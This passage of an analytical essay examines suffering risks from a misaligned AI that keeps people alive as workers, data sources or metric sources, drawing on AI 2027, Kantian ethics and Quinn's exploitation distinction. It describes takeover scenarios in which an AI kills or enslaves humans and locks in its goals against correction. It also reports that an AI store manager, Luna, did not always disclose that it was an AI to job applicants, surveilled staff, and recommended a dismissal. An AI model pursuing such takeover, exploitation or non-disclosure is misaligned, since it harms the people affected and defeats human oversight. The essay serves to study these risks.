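# Advanced AI that uses people as a means, and the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale

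## Suffering risks, AI goals and the idea of using people

Suffering risks, or s-risks, are possible futures that contain severe suffering on an astronomical scale. A small group of researchers has studied them since the mid-2010s, alongside the better-known worry that advanced artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. The usual forecast is that an AI that does not care about human welfare and has no use for people would drive them extinct. But an AI that is equally indifferent to their welfare might use people as workers, as sources of data, or as the source of a score it is trying to raise. It would then have a reason to keep people alive, or to make new ones, but no reason to make their lives better than that use required.

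AI 2027, a scenario written as a fictional history of the years to 2035, includes all three uses. In the story, an AI runs the building of new factories in 2028 and directs human workers in detail through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. A year later robots do nearly everything and people are obsolete. In 2030 a successor AI kills the remaining humans with biological weapons because they are in the way of its expansion. Robots then scan the victims' brains and store the copies for later study or revival. By 2035 the Earth's surface is home to laboratories, datacentres and a population of bioengineered human-like creatures, about as close to humans as corgis are to wolves. These creatures sit in something like an office, watch readouts of the AI's progress and approve of everything, which satisfies some of the AI's inherited drives.

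Nothing in the story suggests that these creatures suffer, and they seem delighted. The overview of s-risks on LessWrong, an online forum, lists an AI that keeps humans as "pets" among the futures that involve neither extinction nor immense suffering. But readers of AI 2027 should worry that the creatures' good mood depends so little on anyone caring about it. The AI has a use for their approval, and if frightened creatures approved more reliably than contented ones, the same drives would favour frightening them.

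*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a harsher version, in which an AI values symmetry and rates human bodies as excellent examples of it. Even this AI would not leave the people living now free, because it could get more symmetry by cloning the most symmetrical person alive and keeping the clones in cheap, compact farms, much as egg producers keep hens. The supplement concludes that a very capable AI would soon find something better than humans for almost any purpose. If that is right, long-lasting use of people is unlikely. The risk therefore depends both on whether an AI that used people could cause suffering on an astronomical scale and on whether any AI would keep using them for long enough.

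### What counts as an s-risk

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as one whose bad outcome would be severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all the suffering in Earth's history so far. Baumann (2018) points out in *A typology of s-risks* that present-day animal farming does not qualify, because an s-risk has to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude. Farming involved the slaughter of about 70 billion land animals in 2020, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*. If farming on that scale falls short, enslaving everyone now alive would presumably fall short too, unless it went on for a very long time or the number of slaves grew enormously.

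The Center on Long-Term Risk uses a different definition, suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", which is judged relative to everything the long-term future might contain. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, notes in its profile of the field that people often mean something narrower still, an outcome worse than human extinction. The choice of definition affects any estimate of probability. A vast and mostly happy civilisation could contain enough suffering to meet Sotala and Gloor's definition simply because of its size, but few people would call it worse than extinction.

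That is partly why Sotala and Gloor distinguish three types of outcome. They start with a simple scoring system in which a mostly happy life counts as +1, a mostly unhappy life as −1, and a person who never exists as 0.

- **A net suffering outcome** occurs when, at some point in time, unhappy lives outnumber happy ones. Take ten people, six of them mostly unhappy. The total is 4 − 6 = −2, which is below the zero of an empty world.
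- **A pan-generational net suffering outcome** has a negative balance over everyone who will ever live. Suppose a second generation of ten follows the first, with nine happy members and one unhappy. It adds +8, the running total rises to +6, and the bad generation was a bad patch. If every later generation repeats the first one's −2, the total never recovers.
- **An astronomical suffering outcome** needs no unhappy majority. Take a civilisation of 10²⁰ people in which one in every thousand lives in hellish conditions and the rest are happy. The balance is overwhelmingly positive, and 10¹⁷ people are in hell, more than ten million times the number of humans alive today.

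One future can belong to more than one type. The calculus is crude, since it gives a dreary life and a life of torture the same −1. Two of the three types also have no minimum size, so an AI that killed everyone except a thousand miserable workers would bring about a net suffering outcome with a score of −1,000. That would be horrific, but too small in scale to be an s-risk. Using people produces an s-risk only if it requires huge numbers of people or lasts for an extraordinarily long time.

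### Incidental, agential and natural causes

Baumann sorts s-risks by how they come about. An incidental s-risk arises when an efficient way of reaching some goal causes a great deal of suffering that nobody is trying to create. Those responsible may be indifferent to the suffering, or they may dislike it but be unwilling to give up efficiency to avoid it. Factory farming follows this pattern on a smaller scale, because the cheapest way to meet the demand for animal products involves wretched conditions for the animals. Experiments on sentient creatures follow the same pattern when they cause suffering in order to gain information.

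In an agential s-risk somebody intends the harm. Baumann's examples are sadism, hatred of an outgroup, excessive punishment, and threats to bring about something terrible in the course of an escalating conflict. A natural s-risk involves no powerful agent at all. Wild animals already live with hunger, disease and predation, and the same conditions might exist on a great many planets. (If humans carried wildlife to those planets, Baumann would class the resulting suffering as incidental.)

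An AI's use of people mostly belongs in the incidental class. Using people for labour is comparable to factory farming, where suffering accompanies production, and extracting data from them is comparable to animal experiments. Baumann gives the example of an AI that runs many simulations to learn about human psychology. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds slavery and experiments on people who had not consented as precedents with human victims. Baumann's list doesn't include an AI that keeps people because its score comes from them, though the case fits his definition well enough.

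Sometimes suffering is itself the means to an end, rather than a side effect. The Center on Long-Term Risk says that slaveholders in general did not intend the suffering they caused, except in corporal punishment. It also classes an AI that creates suffering as a means to some further end as an agential s-risk. On that reading, a single labour camp would cause both kinds of suffering, since the workers' exhaustion would be incidental and the beatings that kept them working would be agential. Sources also draw the line between the two classes differently. 80,000 Hours' summary of the typology lists indifference to other groups among the agential causes, whereas Baumann treats indifference as a mark of the incidental class.

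Baumann warns that all the scenarios he lists might together make up only a small fraction of s-risks. Others may be impossible to foresee, as the atomic bomb was for scholars in the Middle Ages. He also worries about availability bias, the habit of treating an example that comes easily to mind as more typical than it is. People toiling for a machine are very easy to imagine, but that is not evidence that the scenario is likely.

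### Goals, misalignment and proxies

The arguments about AI rest on a distinction between two kinds of goal. An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else. *Risk-Averse AIs*, from the research organisation Forethought, uses the field's standard example of an AI that has ended up with the goal of making paperclips. Escaping human control has no value to this AI in itself, but it becomes an instrumental goal because the AI can expect to make few paperclips under human control. Keeping people alive could also become an instrumental goal if people helped it make paperclips.

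An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from those its developers intended. Misalignment requires neither malice nor awareness, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it a common misconception that a misaligned AI must be conscious to pose a threat. Misalignment could also last a very long time. An AI judges every plan by its current goals, including any plan to change those goals, so it will generally try to make sure that its later versions and successors pursue them too. For this reason, the Center on Long-Term Risk holds that the first AI able to defeat its rivals and lock in its own goals could bring about a state of affairs that nobody could later undo. If that AI found people useful, its goals would determine how it used them for as long as they remained useful.

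Superintelligence means an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) distinguishes it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which surpasses humans in virtually all cognitive capacities, but not necessarily by a vast margin. Intelligence alone would not let an AGI do physical work, so according to the paper, it would probably rely on humans or simple remote-controlled robots for an interim period. A superintelligence would be much better able to control people and would also need them less.

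A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that stands in for what is really wanted. Developers cannot measure human flourishing directly, so they might train a system to raise something they can measure, such as approval, engagement or questionnaire scores. In a blog post about his novel *The Policy*, Alex Towell imagines an AI whose task is to maximise the average score on happiness surveys. It can do this without improving anyone's life, by training people to answer "10/10" or by surveying only those who already report being happy. Unlike the paperclip-maker, an AI like this needs people to achieve its goal, because someone has to fill in the survey.

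### Who counts as a person

"People" has to cover humans now alive, their descendants (including any whom an AI might breed), and human-like beings that an AI makes for a purpose, such as the creatures in the imaginary office. It also has to cover brain emulations, which are computer models of particular brains, detailed enough to behave as those people would. The stored scans in AI 2027 could be used to make such emulations.

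It does not cover every mind that an AI might create. Sotala and Gloor discuss "suffering subroutines", which are worker robots or software agents that an AI might make able to feel pain because pain steers behaviour efficiently. If such agents can suffer, their suffering matters morally and could be immense. But they are not people in the sense above, and arguments about them apply only partly to people, because the AI would be designing these agents from scratch.

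Whether a brain emulation can suffer is disputed. Some theories of consciousness allow that digital minds could, and the Center on Long-Term Risk takes the possibility seriously but calls the position "philosophically controversial". Sotala and Gloor leave open what consciousness and suffering require. If quite simple algorithms are enough for suffering, an AI with no interest in avoiding it will tend to produce a lot of it by accident. It will produce less if suffering requires a specific kind of self-model. Even on that stricter view, an emulation is a strong candidate for suffering, because it reproduces the organisation of a brain that has a human self-model. It would be unable to suffer only if suffering depended on something about living tissue.

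Much of the astronomical scale in the s-risk literature comes from digital minds, because software is easy to copy. Without digital minds, an AI would be limited to biological people, who need food, air and somewhere to live.

### A small literature, mostly about other things

80,000 Hours estimated in 2022 that fewer than 50 people worldwide were working explicitly on s-risks. LessWrong names two organisations whose main research focus is preventing s-risks, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes its research as primarily about reducing conflict and promoting cooperation where powerful AI systems interact. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, it sought $400,000 to complete its 2026 budget. In July 2026, Leighton and Veldran, introducing their paper *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, argued that discussions of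 AI safety still give far too little attention to suffering.

The use of living humans gets very little space in this small literature. Baumann says his examples mainly concern animals and artificial minds because risks to them are likely to be more neglected. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, covers s-risks in an optional note, and its closest example to the use of living humans is digital slavery, in which trillions of artificial minds do computational labour. Sotala and Gloor connect superintelligence with three sources of suffering: suffering subroutines; mind crime, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for harm done to conscious beings that an AI simulates inside its own computations; and flawed realisation, in which an AI gets human values mostly right but one serious error spoils the result. They include simulated humans under mind crime but have no separate category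 for living humans whom an AI keeps because they are useful.

The wider debate about AI risk also tends to pass over this possibility. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of how people argue about the subject, traces one pessimistic argument through 14 chains of reasoning by 12 speakers. A crucial step in the argument is that most possible goals have no place for humans, and it ends in extinction or catastrophic harm. Towell states the alternative most directly. He contrasts the paperclip-maker with an AI that maximises productivity and so values humans "as workers and metrics generators", and he expects the first to lead to extinction and the second to suffering. He is a novelist explaining his plot, and his account is not evidence that anything of the kind would happen.

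## How using people differs from indifference and from cruelty

Towell's paperclip-maker and his productivity-maximiser care equally little about how people feel, but only one of them needs people. Calling both "indifferent" hides that difference. We can tell them apart by asking two questions. In both questions, an agent is "worse off" if it achieves less of its goal, so they apply to an AI whether or not it has feelings.

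- The presence question: would the agent be worse off if the people vanished?
- The suffering question: would it be worse off if only their suffering vanished, and everything else about them stayed the same?

An agent that would lose nothing if the people vanished poses a risk through indifference. It may kill or displace them as obstacles, raw material or bystanders, and its goals give it no reason to keep them. An agent that would lose something if the people vanished, but nothing if only their suffering stopped, is using them, and any suffering is a by-product. If the agent would also lose something when the suffering stopped, the suffering may be functional, meaning that it helps the agent achieve another goal, as a beating does when it makes a prisoner dig faster. Or the agent may want suffering for its own sake, which is cruelty. Offering the agent a painless method that works exactly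 as well would show which it is. A guard who beats prisoners only to make them dig has no reason to refuse the offer, but a sadist would refuse it because he wants them to suffer.

The presence question should assume that people vanish but their matter remains, because a paperclip maximiser that melted people down for their atoms would otherwise lose a little material. Suppose that an equal mass of the same elements appeared in each person's place. The paperclip maximiser would lose nothing, but a slaveholder would be ruined. The answer can also change over time, since an agent that needs people this year may find a more efficient substitute next year.

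| Case | Worse off if the victims vanished? | Worse off if only the suffering vanished? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximiser | No | No | Indifference-based risk |
| Slaveholder | Yes | No for exhaustion, yes for punishment | Use, with by-product and functional suffering |
| Battery farm | Yes | No | Use, with by-product suffering |
| Laboratory animal | Yes | Usually no, but yes if pain is the thing under study | Use, with either kind |
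| Kindly kept pet | Yes | No | Use, with little or no suffering |
| Hostage | Yes | Only if the threat needs it | Use, sometimes with functional suffering |

Battery farming is the clearest example of using animals as a means. If every hen became content overnight, in the same cage and on the same feed, the farmer would sell just as many eggs, so he doesn't need them to be miserable. But his business depends on having hens, so he will pay to feed them, heat the shed and keep disease out. An AI could likewise keep people fed and free of disease for centuries while giving no weight to whether their lives were worth living, so looking after them would not be evidence that it cared about them.

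Slavery is harder to classify, partly because it combines exhaustion with whipping, and partly because some of a worker's pain can be useful to the slaveholder even if he did nothing to arrange it. A worker who could not feel a burn might leave a hand on a hot machine, and the slaveholder would lose the use of that hand. A "yes" to the suffering question therefore does not prove that the agent set out to hurt anyone. Nor does it mean that all the pain is useful, since the warning takes a second and the burn may hurt for weeks.

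In *What We Could Rationally Will*, Parfit (2002) compares two scientists who experiment on animals. One chooses whichever methods produce the best data, regardless of the pain. The other uses only painless methods, though she knows they are less effective. The two questions have the same answers for both scientists, since both need their animals and neither gains anything from pain as such. But the scientists differ in how much they would give up to avoid causing pain. By-product suffering can be slight or enormous depending on how much an agent would give up to avoid it, and an AI that gave no weight to welfare would give up nothing.

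A hostage-taker needs a live victim whom someone else cares about. He may not need the victim to suffer, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. The suffering starts when he wants to prove that he is serious, or when the threat fails and he carries it out to make the next one believable. Sotala and Gloor mention an AI that blackmails other agents by creating minds and mistreating them, or threatening to. Robots could replace these victims only if the other agents cared about robots.

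### Using people and merely using them

Moral philosophers have argued about the use of people since 1785, when Immanuel Kant put forward the principle now known as the Formula of Humanity. It requires us to treat people always as ends in themselves and never merely as means. The word "merely" matters because people can use each other without giving anyone grounds for complaint. Kleingeld cites Kant's example of a client who uses a mason to get a house built, while the mason uses the client to get money. Parfit's examples are a climber who stands on a companion's shoulders and a writer who asks a friend how to spell a word.

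It is less obvious when someone counts as used at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* describes an usher who pushes a spectator aside to reach a child about to fall from a balcony. The usher does something to the spectator to achieve her goal, but it would be odd to say that she uses him. On one account in the entry, an agent uses a person only if she also intends that person's presence or participation to help bring about her goal. The usher doesn't meet this condition, because she could have reached the child more easily if the aisle had been empty. The paperclip maximiser doesn't meet it either, because it doesn't need people to be present to achieve its goal.

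Kant's formula also covers people nobody uses. Mieth and Rosenthal (2022), in *Blind Spots in the Formula of Humanity*, point out that someone who ignores a person in need, when help would be easy, is not using her but still fails to treat her as an end. An AI that let people starve because it had no use for them would also violate the formula.

Kant explains why it is wrong to use someone through the example of a lying promise, whose victim cannot possibly agree to it. The philosophers Christine Korsgaard and Onora O'Neill take him to mean that coercion and deception leave the victim no chance to give or refuse consent. Parfit thinks this reading condemns too much. In one of his cases, a woman asks whether Grey committed a murder. If she learns that he did, she will be unable to hide that she knows, and Grey will kill her, so lying to her saves her life. She cannot consent to the lie because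 it would fail if she knew about it, but she would have good reason to want it.

Parfit instead asks whether people could rationally consent to an act if they knew all the relevant facts. He imagines rescuers at a collapsed building who can save either a stranger's life or another victim's leg. The person with the trapped leg could rationally choose either, because the stranger's life matters too. The stranger could not rationally agree to die for someone else's leg. Saving the stranger is therefore the only act both could rationally consent to, and it is right even if the person with the trapped leg objects.

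Applied to AI, this test rules out both forcing people into a life of misery to produce paperclips and killing them to make room for paperclip factories. It might permit some harmful use. If an AI caused a few volunteers moderate pain and the results saved millions of lives, the volunteers could have sufficient reason to agree. The outcome of the test therefore depends on what people lose and what their loss achieves, and using people is not automatically better or worse than indifference to them.

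Parfit's other objections concern the word "merely". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a rough definition of his, on which we use someone merely as a means if we regard him as a tool, ignore his well-being and moral claims, and would treat him in whatever way best served our aims. A gangster may regard a barista this way, but if he pays for his coffee and leaves, he has done nothing wrong, despite his nasty attitude. *Parfit's Mere Means Principles* (2013), a blog post, gives the similar case of an egoist who saves a life only for the reward.

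The definition can also be too lenient. *Parfit, Derek* (2012), a reader's summary of Parfit's later book *On What Matters*, mentions a slave-owner who lets his slaves rest during the hottest part of the day. If he does so out of some small concern for them, he does not treat them *merely* as tools, but he still keeps slaves. In response, Parfit widens the principle to cover anyone who comes close to treating people merely as means, and narrows it to acts that are also likely to harm those people.

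An AI with the gangster's attitude might trade with people for years and leave them no worse off, so long as paying them was the easiest way to get what it wanted. An AI with the slave-owner's mild benevolence might run labour camps with rest breaks. We would learn less about how an AI would treat people from its attitude towards them than from what it stood to gain and what it was willing to give up. McMahan (2018) makes a related point about killing in *Nonresponsible Killers*, that the main objection is to harming people by using them without their consent, not to having an attitude that one might never act on.

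### Exploiting and eliminating

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Warren Quinn (1989) draws the philosophical distinction closest to the presence question, between harming people to profit from their presence and harming them to remove an obstacle they present. Philosophers now call these exploitative and eliminative harm. McMahan explains that both kinds of agent harm the victim as a means to something, but only the exploiter needs the victim to be there.

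In McMahan's example, someone flees a murderer across a narrow, wobbly bridge on which a hiker is standing. Shaking the bridge to tip the hiker off would be eliminative killing. Running across while foreseeing that she will fall would kill her as a side effect. Grabbing her as a shield, a case added here, would be exploitation. An AI could likewise kill people because they might switch it off, poison them as a side effect of running its factories, or exploit them by putting them to work. Both the people it killed as threats and those it poisoned would be victims of indifference in the sense used here, because its goals would not require them to exist.

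Quinn was revising the doctrine of double effect, the view that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. Under the older doctrine, a slaveholder could excuse the exhaustion of the people he enslaved as an unfortunate side effect of getting the cotton he wanted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, Quinn asks instead whether the agent deliberately involved the victims in something for his own purposes and whether they were harmed through it, even if the harm itself was not useful to him. This test covers suffering that is a by-product, so the slaveholder is as answerable for exhausting people as for whipping them.

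Quinn thinks that exploitation is harder to justify than elimination, because the exploiter presumes that the victim is available for his purposes. Reibetanz (1998), in *A problem for the doctrine of double effect*, replies that this argument would also condemn some permissible acts, because people can perform them for the reasons Quinn finds objectionable. McMahan argues that eliminative killing is also usually wrong when it saves only one person from a threat for which the victim is not responsible.

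Even if Quinn is right, his ranking does not show that a future of exploited people would be worse than extinction. It compares how hard two acts are to justify when the harm is the same, and here the harms would be very different. A misaligned AI would not look for a justification anyway. The distinction is useful for forecasting because it implies what the agent would do next. An eliminator is finished once the people are gone, whereas an exploiter has a reason to keep them, and perhaps to breed more.

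### The well-treated pet

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, remarked that if humans were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) argues that this would be a disaster even if the owners were kind. It uses the political philosopher Philip Pettit's definition of domination, in which one party dominates another if it has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to track the other party's interests as that party sees them. An owner with this capacity dominates the pet even if the owner never interferes.

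Sparrow considers several ways a friendly AI might escape the charge. If it interfered only for people's own good, it would be a benevolent dictator. Asking people what they want and carrying out their wishes would not be enough either, because power is compatible with freedom only if those subject to it can block decisions they reject, and a superintelligence could defeat any attempt to block it. Finally, its developers might somehow guarantee that it would never *want* to act against human interests. Sparrow admits that this stretches Pettit's ideas to their limits, but he holds that people would still be at the machine's mercy unless it were *unable* to act against them.

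That last step is the easiest to reject. If an AI is certain never to use its power against anyone, many people will wonder what its subjects have lost. But even if Sparrow's argument fails in this extreme case, it still separates complaints about welfare from complaints about status, which are easy to confuse. A happy pet's only complaint, if it has any, is about its status. A trillion happy pets could have that complaint without adding to the world's suffering, so their situation might be a moral catastrophe but would not be an s-risk.

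Domination is not quite the same as use, since a benevolent AI that had no use for people would still dominate them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that concerns use directly. An elderly salesman threatens to tell the office that a colleague is a lesbian unless she gets him some sales leads. Everyone in the office already knows, and the company allows him to have the leads anyway. She takes the threat for an ill-judged joke and helps him. Some philosophers think he wrongs her by treating her merely as a means, even though she is not harmed. Others think only his attitude is at fault.

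Domination may itself cause some suffering. Sparrow expects that people living at a machine's mercy would pander to it, much as dogs and cats try to please their owners, and might live in fear that their good luck would end. But the office creatures in AI 2027 don't appear to have this fear. Their situation should appall anyone who objects to using people because it is disrespectful, though someone concerned only with suffering might find little wrong with it.

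### Does usefulness mean suffering?

In a 2025 post about his novel, Towell sums up the danger from an AI as extinction if people have no instrumental value to it, and suffering if they have some. He lists harvesting solar energy and doing mathematical computations as goals that risk extinction, and raising human productivity and speeding up human learning as goals that risk suffering. This is a reasonable first guess, because an agent that gains nothing from keeping people alive has one fewer reason to do so, but both halves of the rule have exceptions.

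People might survive even if an AI had no use for them. Towell compares them to ants whose hill lies in the path of a new highway, but most anthills are not in a highway's path. People could live on at the margins if the AI's plans had limits, or if it gave human survival even a little weight and sparing people took few resources. Their survival would depend on the AI's goals, since an AI that wanted to turn all available matter into paperclips would eventually build everywhere.

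People an AI had no use for might also suffer for a long time before they died out. Wild animals suffer without being useful to anyone, and if an AI drove humans off good farmland, they could live in similar misery for generations. Their suffering would probably fall well short of astronomical, since nobody would have a reason to increase their numbers.

Useful people might be content. The pet and the barista are both useful, and neither has to suffer. Sotala and Gloor contrast two predictions about an economy of hard-working brain emulations. The economist Robin Hanson expects the emulations to be generally happy, whereas Bostrom warns that anxious or unhappy minds might be more productive. Both predictions concern useful workers, so usefulness alone doesn't determine whether they suffer. That depends on which moods make for good work, and on whether anyone would pay to improve the others.

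Usefulness also doesn't guarantee survival. A surgeon who kills a healthy patient to give his organs to five others uses the patient by killing him. An AI might need only a single scan of each person's brain, in which case it would have no further need for people once it had scanned them.

To support the second half of his slogan, Towell gives reasons why an AI might want people to suffer, beyond simply neglecting them. He suggests that suffering might speed up learning, that it is very effective for conditioning behaviour, and that it could make people more predictable, because comfortable people grow independent and resist control. An AI that relied on such functional suffering would have a reason to resist any improvement in people's lives. But he offers no evidence for these claims, and without them, usefulness explains why an AI would keep people but not what their lives would be like.

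### How each danger would end, and what might prevent it

Harm from indifference is more self-limiting than harm from use. An AI that treats people as obstacles stops harming them once they are dead or out of its way. An AI that uses people continues until it reaches its goal, finds a better tool, runs out of people or someone stops it. If its goal has no end point and no better tool exists, it could keep using people for as long as it exists.

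Better tools have ended or reduced some kinds of exploitation. Sotala and Gloor report West's (2017) argument that people who tolerate cruelty for the sake of efficiency are generally "not evil, just lazy". Growing meat from cell cultures could end factory farming simply by being cheaper, and industrial machinery has already reduced the demand for slaves. West concedes that efficient solutions could also involve suffering, for example in game worlds full of sentient characters.

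A substitute would end by-product suffering because the AI would no longer need the victims. It would end functional suffering if it did the same job without the pain. It would not end cruelty, because a sadist wants the victims to suffer. People whom an AI no longer needed might not go free. Use can come before extinction, as it does for the workers in AI 2027, so the same people could meet both of the slogan's fates.

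Some safeguards would work against both dangers. An AI that could not overpower humanity could neither exterminate nor enslave it, and an AI that truly cared about human welfare would not want to. Weaker safeguards may reduce one danger and increase the other. Keeping humans indispensable to an AI's projects would give it a reason not to kill them, but also a reason to hold on to them by force. A rule against letting humanity die out would permit a human battery farm, while a rule against causing suffering would forbid the farm but permit painless extermination. Towell raises this last problem when he asks whether preventing all suffering means preventing all existence. He also asks how such a rule would define suffering and how it would treat painful medical care.

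An AI with a modest concern for welfare would, like Parfit's more scrupulous scientist, accept a somewhat less effective method to avoid causing pain. That could eliminate a great deal of by-product suffering wherever a painless method worked almost as well. Functional suffering would be harder to eliminate, because the AI would have to give up whatever the suffering helped it achieve. Sotala and Gloor advise looking first for measures that reduce the risk of suffering without raising the risk of extinction, or the reverse, so that people who rank the two outcomes differently can support the same work.

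Sparrow wants people to keep the power to overrule the AI rather than depend on its good intentions. That power would protect them from both exploitation and elimination, but he doubts that anyone could keep it over a superintelligence. He therefore concludes that concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt research that might produce one.

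## People as workers

A capable AI might need human labour because it would have few ways to do physical work itself. Datacentres run on electricity from power stations that people maintain, and people also replace failed pumps and dig trenches for new cables. An AI that killed everyone before robots could do this work would soon lose its power supply. But it might need people for only a few years, which is far too short for an s-risk unless it also found a way to increase the number of workers enormously.

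Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, explain why physical labor is likely to be scarce. Cognitive work leaves plenty of records for an AI to train on, such as documents and meeting notes, whereas data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. The technology behind cognitive work also improves faster. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. Davidson and Hadshar guess that robots take between one and four years to double in efficiency. Developers can also run millions of copies of a powerful AI as soon as they have trained it, but building millions of humanoid robots would take years, even from a perfect design.

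### From human hands to robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar use the term "industrial explosion" for a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect it to start later than the rapid improvement of AI software and to have three stages.

In the first, AI-directed human labour, people do the physical work and AI systems tell them how. Workers carry phones or other devices with cameras and microphones, and an AI watches what each of them is doing and gives advice in real time. It also uses the recordings to improve how whole factories run, and coordinates people on complicated projects by changing the plan as they go. This needs no new kind of machine, so it could spread quickly, depending on regulation and how well people adapt.

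Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this stage could raise physical output about tenfold. AI direction might double the average worker's output by bringing it close to that of the best workers. Better organisation might triple the output of ordinary firms. The manual workforce might also double as people who had lost office jobs to AI took up physical work. Multiplied together, these gains would raise output twelvefold, or roughly tenfold. The first two may partly overlap, since some firms do better than others partly because they employ better workers. Davidson and Hadshar call the paper a rough research note and say they are uncertain about the size of the gains. The growth in the manual workforce matters most here because it means that, on this forecast, better AI would at first put more people into manual labour.

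It is hard to say how those people would fare. Davidson and Hadshar concede that workers might lose some of their freedom in exchange for the extra productivity. Wages for physical work could rise because it would be the only human work still in demand, but an influx of former office workers would push them down. AI instructions might also make workers more interchangeable, which would narrow differences in pay.

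In the second stage, fully autonomous robot factories take over. The change would be gradual. Many early robots would be humanoid, because most equipment fits human bodies, and people might keep operating old machines while the factories made new ones for robots. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots eventually to outperform the best human labourers at every task. Human bodies show that machines with human abilities are physically possible, and evolution is unlikely to have reached the limit of what a body can do, because it is a blind search. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things faster than large ones can, and nobody would need human manual labour by then. Davidson and Hadshar stress that none of this is inevitable, since people could choose to stop along the way.

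People's work during the first stage may also help to end that stage. Robots are held back by a lack of data on physical tasks, and workers who wore cameras and microphones all day would record that data. An AI could get good work out of people for a few years, then use the recordings to train robots to replace them.

### Robots so far

IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025) describes a plant near Mount Fuji where FANUC, a Japanese manufacturer of industrial robots, has used robots to assemble other robots since 2001. They work day and night, without lights, heating or human supervision. The plant has not set off runaway growth in 25 years, most likely because assembly is only one step in making a robot. A self-sustaining robot economy would also have to make the parts, the machines that make the parts, and the machines that make those machines.

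General-purpose robots are at a much earlier stage. Davidson and Hadshar counted fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots produced by May 2025, even after adding together figures that probably overlap. More than half were "social-interaction & companion" robots, which are unsuited to work such as repairing power lines. Davidson and Hadshar estimated that a humanoid costs between $30,000 and $150,000 to make.

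Andon Labs is a startup that puts AI systems in charge of real businesses to find out how they fail. According to Blooloop's *Andon Market*, the company still thought in 2026 that general-purpose robots were not ready to staff a shop, so its AI hired people.

### Working for an AI in 2026

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and handed it to Luna, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) built on Anthropic's Claude. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna received $100,000, a corporate card and an instruction to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices, advertised for staff and interviewed them by phone. Some applicants got an offer after a single call of five to fifteen minutes, and Luna did not always tell them it was an AI unless they asked. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports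 that Luna watches its employees through the shop's security cameras. Fortune (2026) describes another Andon Labs agent that recruited a barista for a café in much the same way.

In July 2026 Luna, an AI managing a San Francisco store, recommended dismissing an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) presents this as an early glimpse of working for an AI. Judging by the logs, Luna seems to have been forgetful rather than harsh. It had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it, and when Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules, it proposed a warning. It chose dismissal only after a staff member at the lab asked whether the worker was really the right fit. Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson, admitted that this was a leading question (Mint, *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San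 Francisco retail store*). People at the lab then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

The shop's workers are free to leave, and Andon Labs, rather than Luna, employs them, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* reports that when an employee said they were popping out mid-shift, Luna ordered them to come straight back. The door camera showed an empty shop, and Luna wrote up the incident. An unnamed employee told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had. Felix Carson, who also works there, told TIME that being managed by an AI was "nauseating" but that he needed the work.

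RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for single tasks. Semafor reports more than 11,000 job advertisements on the site, including counting pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour and playing exhibition badminton for $100 an hour. One agent helping to run a convention noticed the beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. Nobody has to accept a task, but the site pays workers only when the job is complete, so they bear the risk of doing it badly or late.

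It is unclear how much real demand there is. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* suggested at the launch that the platform might be a joke. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) puts the number of people on the site in the hundreds of thousands. If that figure and Semafor's are both roughly right, would-be workers greatly outnumber jobs, which fits the experience of the reporter in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), who earned nothing. The company's profile at Y Combinator, a startup investor, is more optimistic and mentions an AI-managed laundromat and data collection for AI and robotics companies. Some of these workers may therefore already be helping to build machines that could replace them.

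Petersson expects that AI systems "will be bottlenecked by physical labor" as they improve. None of these examples shows such a shortage, and at his own shop the bottleneck has been Luna, the AI manager. Two doctors who visited in June could not buy a mug because Luna was offline and nobody had authorised the employee on duty to take their money. Within five months of opening, the shop's bank balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,186. Luna's staff would probably have sold more mugs without its direction, whereas the first stage of Davidson and Hadshar's forecast requires AI direction to make people much more productive.

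### When a worker is worth keeping

For labour, Davidson and Hadshar's figures strongly support the replacement objection, the claim that an advanced AI would soon find something cheaper than people. They imagine robots that can do any physical task a person can. A manual labourer in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, at twice the average worker's pace, would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in about five months. New factories are slow and expensive to build, which raises their estimate to between one and two years, but savings on human engineers and managers lower it to about one year.

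Even so, a better machine does not make every worker useless on the day it appears. An AI that gave no weight to anyone's welfare would keep a worker as long as

output > upkeep + supervision + surplus from the best other use of the same resources.

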